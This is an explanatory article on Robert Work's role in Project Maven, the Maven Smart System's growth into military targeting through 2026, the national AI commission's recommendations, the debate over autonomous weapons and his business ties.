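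In May Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, told staff that the company would not seek another Maven contract. Google then published AI principles that included a promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance.

Work responded at a conference on 26 June. By then he was advising Govini, a data company that works with the Pentagon. He said he was "alarmed", and that Google's employees had created "an enormous moral hazard" for themselves. The term normally describes people who take risks because someone else will bear the losses. Work's point was that refusing also does harm, which people outside Google would suffer. He accepted that Maven's output might lead to "us taking a shot", but said it might also save 500 Americans, 500 allies or 500 innocent civilians from an attack. He said his team had picked drone video because it was the "absolutely least objectionable thing" they could ask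 for.

This argument is serious because analysts who miss a bomb-maker or mistake a family for fighters can get people killed, and better software might prevent some of those mistakes. An American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021. Maven played no part in it, but one Maven team member later claimed the victims would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the project. Nobody can know that, and the algorithms' record gives little reason to be confident. Defense One's *Google’s Withdrawal from Pentagon AI Project Risks US Lives, Says Work* (2018) reported an objection from Heather Roff, a Cambridge researcher who spoke later at the same conference, that counting "lives saved" hides a technology's less direct effects. Easier targeting, for instance, may lead commanders to strike more often.

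Work's other argument concerned Google's AI centre in Beijing. He said the Chinese military would end up using whatever the centre worked on, because the Chinese government requires companies to share technology with the armed forces. Google denied working with the Chinese military. In 2019 Elsa Kania, an adjunct fellow at CNAS, said there did not seem to be definitive evidence in open sources that Google's activities in China had directly benefited the Chinese military, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Pentagon Warns Silicon Valley About Aiding Chinese Military*. If Work was right about the centre, that would be a good reason to criticise Google's management, but it wouldn't show that the employees were wrong about Maven.

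Google's withdrawal did less to stop the project than either side implied. Google's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. A startup called Xnor.ai then maintained them until Apple bought the company in early 2020 and ended the work. Microsoft and Amazon supplied algorithms too. Google soon moved closer to the Pentagon again. In September 2018 it hired Andrew Moore to run AI at Google Cloud. Moore was co-chairing a CNAS task force on AI with Work at the time, as The Next Web's *Google Cloud’s new AI head comes with his own ties* (2018) pointed out. Google dropped its promise about weapons and surveillance less than seven years after making it.

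### From watching video to choosing targets

In June 2018 Patrick Shanahan set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to spread AI to other parts of the Pentagon, and Jack Shanahan left Maven to run it. The centre took on jobs such as predicting when equipment would break down. In 2022 the Pentagon merged it into a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO).

Maven had stayed with the under secretary for intelligence, but that year the Pentagon divided it too. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery, took over the computer-vision models. The CDAO handled text and paid for Palantir's licences. The handover was slow, and in October 2022 an official blamed Congress for the delay (Demarest, 2022, *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*). NGA's part became a program of record in 2023.

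A more important change had begun outside these offices in 2018, when Cukor asked several organisations to develop a single screen showing Maven's detections, other intelligence and the location of friendly forces. Palantir, which combines data from incompatible systems, had shown little interest in AI, and its Pentagon business was shrinking. Its prototype eventually won out and became the Maven Smart System. Maven's algorithms find objects in images, while the Maven Smart System displays those findings with other data and takes users through the steps to a strike.

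In 2017 Cukor said that AI would not be selecting targets "any time soon". In the summer of 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps ran a test in North Carolina in which a program scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. After soldiers confirmed the choice, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024).

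Work's memo had described expansion only into other kinds of intelligence. Cukor, the corps's commander Michael Kurilla and its artillery expert Joe O'Callaghan took the project into operations, using money that intelligence officials had planned to spend on analysis. The change would not have surprised Work, whose ambition went beyond the memo. He told Manson that he saw AI as a step towards autonomy, including what he called "autonomy at rest", a digital system that would find targets and act as mission control.

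Probasco's study of the corps contains the best-known measure of what the system can do. In exercises called Scarlet Dragon, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a 2003 Iraq war cell with more than 2,000. That is a large reduction in staff even if the comparison is generous, but the software can't account for all of it, because the corps was firing at practice targets while the earlier cell was fighting a war with 2003 communications. The study relied on interviews and observation and gives no error rates for either cell.

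Army leaders hoped units would eventually choose or dismiss 1,000 targets an hour. If a 20-person cell split the decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per target.

The corps deployed to Europe within 48 hours of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and by May it was regularly using Maven to pass on the locations of Russian forces. Officers called them "points of interest" to avoid suggesting that the United States was fighting. They sent 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest day. This was Maven's first major test against a modern army, and it initially went badly. The algorithms could not recognise objects in snow or tell a working tank from one whose turret had blown off. Detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent, and recovered only after the team collected new satellite images and the vendors retrained the models.

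American forces were soon using the system for their own strikes. On 2 February 2024 they hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack killed three American soldiers in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that month that computer vision had helped narrow down the targets. The command had also used it to find rocket launchers in Yemen and vessels in the Red Sea. Moore said that people checked what the software proposed. She added that a program the command had tested for recommending weapons and the order of attack often did worse than people.

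### The Maven Smart System in 2025 and 2026

In May 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract to extend the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in a region or field (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). The contract had a ceiling of $480 million, which the Pentagon raised to nearly $1.3 billion a year later. NATO bought its own version in the spring of 2025.

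The system had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and about 50,000 in January 2026. By September the number had passed 100,000, a growth that a senior official linked to the war with Iran in Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October, according to Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, and the Coast Guard included it in its plans in November. It has also spread well beyond targeting, into logistics, readiness and budgeting, as Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reported. (Stanley, a former head of Project Maven, now runs the CDAO.)

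On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg, who holds Work's old post, ordered officials to make the Maven Smart System a program of record by the end of September. He also moved its management from NGA to the CDAO. Program-of-record status gives the system its own line in the defence budget and requires the services to organise training and maintenance. Eight days before the deadline, Harper still described the change as something officials had been instructed to make.

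In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), Probasco doubted that Maven would have grown so fast if it had had this status from the start, because it had benefited from having "very little structure". That supports Work's decision to keep Maven outside normal procurement. A former senior defence official was more worried that the Pentagon could be locked into Palantir for a decade if it made the company's software its main platform for command.

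The system now includes large language models as well as computer vision. Users can question it in ordinary language, look for patterns in thousands of detections and ask for possible courses of action, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. The explainer draws partly on unpublished Palantir documents. An NGA official told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. The official was anonymous and CSIS does not explain how anyone measured this, so the figure is best treated as an impression.

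Anthropic's Claude was the first such model in the system, and its use led to a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In early 2026 the company refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which requires contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court. Unlike Google's protesters in 2018, Anthropic was willing to do military work but objected to particular uses. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to provide their technology on classified networks.

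### Errors and civilian harm

Computer vision has improved since Somalia, but its accuracy still depends heavily on where the military uses it. In tests with the 18th Airborne Corps, analysts identified objects correctly 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent. The accuracy of models that worked in deserts fell to 30 per cent or lower in the Philippines, where the background was green and the objects were different. In 2023 the team began a large effort to collect images of Chinese ships, and a model has since recognised a Chinese destroyer in a demonstration. At sea, however, a drop of spray on a boat's only camera can disrupt tracking.

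People are supposed to catch these errors, as Work always said they should, and sometimes they do. Probasco found that soldiers in the exercises switched off algorithms when they noticed accuracy falling. But one officer described to Manson how he approved the software's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." A person who works like that is formally in control but may be adding very little. CSIS states that the system can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour or judgement, but the figures it gives in support cover speed and staffing, not mistaken strikes.

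The war with Iran greatly increased the pace. American forces used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in 38 days, about 340 a day. On the first day, 28 February 2026, a Tomahawk missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab. The attack killed at least 165 children, teachers and parents, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*. The building had once been part of a neighbouring military base. The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary American investigation found Central Command officers had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data.

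According to these findings, the blame lies with an old record and the people who failed to check it. The findings do not establish whether Maven or Claude had any part in choosing the school, though Air Force Times raised the question. The case matters for Maven either way, because by 2024 Central Command's version was drawing on 179 sources of data, and an error in any of them can reach a target list. Human reviewers then have to catch the error, and they have little time to do so when there are 1,000 strikes in a day.

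More time might not have prevented the Minab school strike. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that officials ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence before the strike. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concluded that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, and called for reform and accountability within the US military.

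## Return to CNAS and the national AI commission, from 2017 on

Work returned to CNAS within eight weeks of leaving the Pentagon. CNAS (2017) announced on 6 September 2017 that he was rejoining as distinguished senior fellow for defense and national security. In January 2018 CNAS (2018) named him senior counselor for defense and put him in charge of a new AI task force. The same announcement named Victoria Nuland, a former diplomat, as chief executive, so Work was not running the centre again. The task force, and then a commission that Congress created, let him argue for a national AI policy as well as a military one.

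### The CNAS task force

The Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and National Security began on 15 March 2018. Work chaired it with Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, and Scharre was executive director. CNAS (2018) listed 14 other members, including Flournoy, Shivon Zilis of OpenAI and Neuralink, several academics, and an executive from BAE Systems.

At the launch briefing, Scharre gave the members five questions, according to CNAS's *Transcript* (2018): how the United States could keep its lead in AI research, how the government could buy and use what companies were inventing, how it should counter malicious uses such as Twitter bots and home-made armed drones, how it could keep its own use of AI safe and lawful, and how the country would cope with the economic disruption.

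Work compared AI with the space race and wanted a national AI agency, with a push from the White House. He also thought China was now doing to the United States what the United States had once done to the Soviet Union. "I feel like this is what it feels like to be offset," he said, and he dated the Chinese effort to 1996.

Scharre did not yet know what the task force would produce, and its members did not have to agree on anything. The task force's main product was CNAS's *The American AI Century*, published in December 2019 with a foreword by Work. Three CNAS researchers, Martijn Rasser, Megan Lamberth and Ainikki Riikonen, wrote it with contributions from the task force. The 25 recommendations are therefore the researchers' own, and not all the task force members signed them.

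They wanted the federal government to spend $25 billion a year on AI research by fiscal year 2025. By their figures, unclassified defence spending on AI research was about $4 billion in 2020, and the White House had requested nearly $1 billion for the rest of the government, so they were proposing roughly a fivefold increase. The proposed spending was still much smaller than Work's comparison implied. Amir Husain, a task force member who ran the AI company SparkCognition, had pointed out at the launch that the space programme took 3 to 4.5 per cent of the federal budget for about a decade, while $25 billion was little more than half of one per cent of the 2019 budget.

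The other proposals included more visas for skilled workers, subsidies for American chip factories, and export controls, agreed with allies, on chipmaking machines. Very few of the proposals concerned weapons or military organisation.

### The national commission

The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019 created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) to advise Congress and the president. Congress and the executive branch nominated the 15 commissioners, according to NSCAI's *Preface*. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission. Moore was a member, as were Safra Catz, the head of Oracle, and Andrew Jassy, who then ran Amazon's cloud business.

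Work's formal title was vice chair, though many accounts call him co-chair. The commission itself used both titles. NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations*, from October 2020, opened with a letter from the "co-chairs", but Schmidt and Work's letter in the final report was titled *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*.

In January 2020 Work described "a lot of interaction" among the commission, the CNAS team and the White House, according to CNAS's *Transcript from U.S. AI Strategy Event* (2020). He said the commission had kept most recommendations out of its first interim report because it was writing the final one for whoever won the 2020 election. Rasser (2019) had argued that officials should not wait that long, and the CNAS report gave them something to act on in the meantime.

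The commission's final report came out on 1 March 2021 and ran to 756 pages. Work warned that the American military could lose its technical advantage within a decade, as Defense One (2021) reported. The main military goal was an "AI-ready" Pentagon by 2025. NSCAI's *AI and Warfare* defined this as a force with basic digital skills and the software and infrastructure to use AI throughout its training, exercises and operations. The Pentagon was to set performance goals and define a single network for all the services by the end of 2021. The commission also wanted annual spending on military AI research to rise from about $1.5 billion to $8 billion by 2025, according to Marine Corps Times (2021).

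These chapters are closer to the Third Offset than to the CNAS report. NSCAI's *Final Report* called for new operating concepts, strong leadership from the top and the removal of weapons ill suited to AI-enabled warfare. Work had been asking for the first two since 2014. A CNAS (2020) paper from the previous December had also used his terms, human-machine collaboration and combat teaming, to outline a concept for "high-intensity algorithmic operations".

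### What happened to the recommendations

Congress had started early. The defence act for fiscal year 2021, which became law two months before the final report, adopted several proposals from the commission's interim reports. The later record is mixed:

| NSCAI recommendation | What followed |
|---|---|
| A senior Pentagon steering committee on emerging technology | Congress authorised one in the 2021 act |
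| $8 billion a year for military AI research by 2025 | The Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI in fiscal year 2025 |
| AI delivery teams at every combatant command | In June 2021 the deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, announced data teams for all 11 commands |
| A joint network architecture by the end of 2021 | Hicks signed an implementation plan in March 2022 |
| A digital service academy to train government technologists | Congress did not create it |
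| A White House technology council under the vice president | No president set one up |
| A public statement that only people can authorise the use of nuclear weapons | The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" |

The cheap organisational ideas did well, unlike the expensive ones. Spending is also hard to judge because the commission and the CNAS researchers counted it differently. The commission's starting figure for military AI research was $1.5 billion and the CNAS researchers' was $4 billion, so the commission's $8 billion target was either a fivefold increase or a doubling.

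The commission wanted $32 billion a year for research outside defence by 2026. It proposed to get there by doubling the budget every year, and five doublings of $1 billion make exactly $32 billion. The number looks more like a statement of ambition than an estimate of what researchers could usefully spend. In May 2024 a bipartisan group of senators still named it as a goal.

Whether the Pentagon was "AI-ready" by 2025 is a matter of opinion, since the commission left the Pentagon to set the criteria. The Maven Smart System still reached only a small fraction of the force that year. In December the Pentagon opened a chatbot service, GenAI.mil, to about three million staff. That met the demand for access to software but fell far short of using AI throughout operations.

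CNAS and the commission agreed most closely on chips, and the government did act on that issue. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in incentives for American chip factories. That October, the Commerce Department restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China, and Japan and the Netherlands followed in 2023. Neither group deserves much credit for the subsidies, because the pandemic had caused a chip shortage and Congress had its own reasons to act. Both groups also wanted to admit more foreign AI specialists, but Congress left the annual limit on H-1B visas for skilled workers at 85,000, and in 2025 President Trump added a $100,000 fee for new applications.

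The commission closed in October 2021. Schmidt then founded the Special Competitive Studies Project to continue its work, and Work joined the board of advisers. In October 2023 Work co-wrote an article in The Hill arguing that the United States needed strong patent rights to compete with China, also a theme of the commission. The CNAS task force continued too, and in August 2021 CNAS (2021) named Sarah Sewall, of the intelligence agencies' investment fund In-Q-Tel, as Work's new co-chair. Jack Shanahan, Maven's first director, became a member.

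### From "in the loop" to "appropriate levels of human judgment"

In *20YY*, Work and Brimley expected that as machines improved, they would need people in the loop less often, although people would still authorise lethal attacks. Work sounded stricter in office. He told a Washington Post forum in March 2016 that the Pentagon would not delegate lethal authority to a machine, except where events moved faster than people could react, as in cyber or electronic warfare. He added that a rival might be more willing to delegate, and that the United States would then have to decide how to compete.

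At the task force launch two years later, he said that "as of this point" the Pentagon was intent on trying to keep humans in the loop. He again expected authoritarian states to rely less on people than democracies would, this time citing Soviet plans to automate the whole process of finding and striking targets. He went further in a press article reposted by WestExec, Flournoy's consulting firm, saying the United States had to convince the public that it did not intend to develop lethal autonomous weapons, only technology to counter Russian and Chinese work.

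The Pentagon's written policy never ruled out autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09, which Scharre helped to write before he joined CNAS, dates from November 2012. It defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets without further human involvement. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a person has selected. Both kinds must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not define the appropriate level. Senior officials must approve a lethal autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding, with exceptions for some defensive systems under human supervision.

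The directive therefore does not require a human "in the loop", who approves each step, or even "on the loop", who watches and can intervene. The Pentagon revised it in January 2023 and kept the key phrase about human judgment. The revision added the department's ethical principles for AI and set up a working group to support the reviews. In an annotated copy from CNAS (2023), Scharre welcomed this "bureaucratic machinery". Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the revision, had been research director of the CNAS task force.

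Work spelled out the permissive reading in CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), published eight weeks after the commission's final report. His seven principles require weapons to operate under a responsible human chain of command. Only people may decide to start a sequence of actions that could kill someone, and they can never transfer responsibility to a machine. Whoever authorises an attack must know enough about the weapon, the target and the surroundings to judge whether the attack is lawful. The weapon may then complete the attack without supervision, within the limits its commanders have set, and this satisfies the standard of appropriate human judgment. Commanders must act if a weapon seems not to be working as intended, and must investigate any unintended attack on civilians.

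Work's best example is the CBU-105, a bomb that American forces used in Iraq in 2003. It glides to a group of armoured vehicles and releases 40 small munitions, each of which finds its own target within seconds. Having a person control each munition would take 40 operators. Nobody demands such control over an ordinary shell after it leaves the gun, and Work argued that a rule requiring it could lead commanders to return to less accurate weapons.

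In this case, though, a person has already chosen the group of vehicles, so the Pentagon classes the bomb as semi-autonomous. Work's principles also cover weapons that search an area for targets nobody has yet seen. With these, a person decides only whether to activate the weapon, so much depends on how large the area is, how long the search lasts and who else is there. Work acknowledged these factors but proposed no limits on them.

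### The argument over a ban

Supporters of a treaty, including the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, do not accept that activating a weapon is the same as deciding to attack a particular target. The law of war requires attackers to tell fighters from civilians and to weigh expected civilian deaths against military gain. They argue that these judgements depend on the situation at the moment of attack, which a commander who launched a weapon hours earlier cannot know. If the weapon then kills the wrong people, it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible, because the commander may not have foreseen the deaths and the programmer did not intend them. Many also think it is wrong for a machine to choose who dies, even if it makes fewer mistakes than a human would. They fear that cheap autonomous weapons would spread widely and start fights by accident,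 a danger that Brimley and Scharre had raised in 2014.

Work replied that people remain responsible whatever the weapon does, and that better machines could save civilians. In January 2021 he told a commission meeting that there was a "moral imperative" to at least explore this possibility. His CNAS paper cited an analysis that found that mistaken identification caused about half of the civilian casualties American forces inflicted in Afghanistan, and that people made most of those mistakes. But people also made most of the identifications in that war, so the figure can't show that a machine would have done better. In the Maven tests with the 18th Airborne Corps, analysts were considerably more accurate than the algorithms.

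He also wrote that weapons with autonomous functions had been safe and reliable for eight decades. Most of his examples are homing weapons, which attack a target a person has already chosen. The record for weapons that search for targets on their own is very thin. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile never saw combat. LOCAAS, a small missile designed to search 62 square miles for rocket launchers, never entered service because Pentagon leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high. Work fairly took this as evidence of American restraint, but it also means there is no combat record to examine. The Patriot air-defence system, another of his examples, has been used in combat. In 2003 Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq, killing three aircrew.

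The commission's reasons for opposing a ban on autonomous weapons were more practical. NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* gave three. States had been discussing the subject at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. Nobody could check compliance without inspecting the code inside other countries' weapons. And Russia and China would probably ignore a treaty that bound the United States and its allies.

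The second reason is the strongest, since a software update could remove the need for human approval without any visible change to the weapon. But it isn't decisive, because the commission itself wanted Russia and China to promise that only people would authorise nuclear strikes, while accepting that nobody could verify such promises. It thought they "could still be stabilizing", and supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons could make the same argument. The commission did leave room for narrower agreements if states could find a way to verify them.

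Parts of the commission's chapter, including the warning about less accurate weapons, match Work's paper almost word for word, so he probably contributed to the chapter. The Pentagon does not seem to have adopted his principles. In January 2026, *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026) was still urging the Pentagon to codify rules for using lethal autonomous weapons.

### Company boards and donors

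While Work was arguing for more military AI, he held positions at companies that could profit from it. He joined the board of Raytheon, one of the largest American missile makers, in 2017 and kept his seat after its merger with United Technologies in 2020. In June 2020 he became chairman of Govini, the data company he had been advising, and of SparkCognition Government Systems. NSCAI continued for another 16 months, and in March 2021 it recommended a fivefold increase in military AI research.

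The SparkCognition appointment looks worst, because the company had launched the task force with CNAS and Husain had sat on it. After the commission reported, the company's subsidiary, SparkGov, used the findings in its marketing. *Key Takeaways From the NSCAI’s Final Report on Artificial Intelligence* offered the perspective of a startup "focused on the federal and national security market". Other commissioners had such ties too. Oracle, Amazon, Microsoft and Google all had senior people on the commission, and all sold cloud computing, which the Pentagon would need to carry out the recommendations.

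NSCAI answered concerns about its openness by pointing to five public meetings and more than 2,500 pages of released documents. A lawsuit by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, had forced some of this openness. A federal judge ruled in December 2019 that NSCAI had to answer freedom-of-information requests, and in June 2020 that it also had to hold open meetings.

CNAS has faced similar criticism. The Center for International Policy, a Washington group critical of military spending, calculated in 2020 that CNAS had received about $9 million from the US government and defence contractors since 2014, more than any other leading think tank except RAND. The Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence on government, argued in 2021 that CNAS had recommended policies that would benefit its donors without disclosing this in the reports. CNAS maintains that it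 keeps full control of its research, does not lobby and names its donors on its website every year.

Work held his main views before he took his board seats. He was writing about salvos of guided weapons in 2006 and robotic warfare in 2014, so he is unlikely to have got these ideas from Raytheon or SparkCognition. But readers still needed to know about his business interests to judge his advice, and a list of donors does not show which companies an author helps to run. The author's note in his 2021 CNAS paper on autonomous weapons describes his government career and names his own consulting firm, but does not mention Raytheon, which makes the Patriot, or either of the companies he was chairing.
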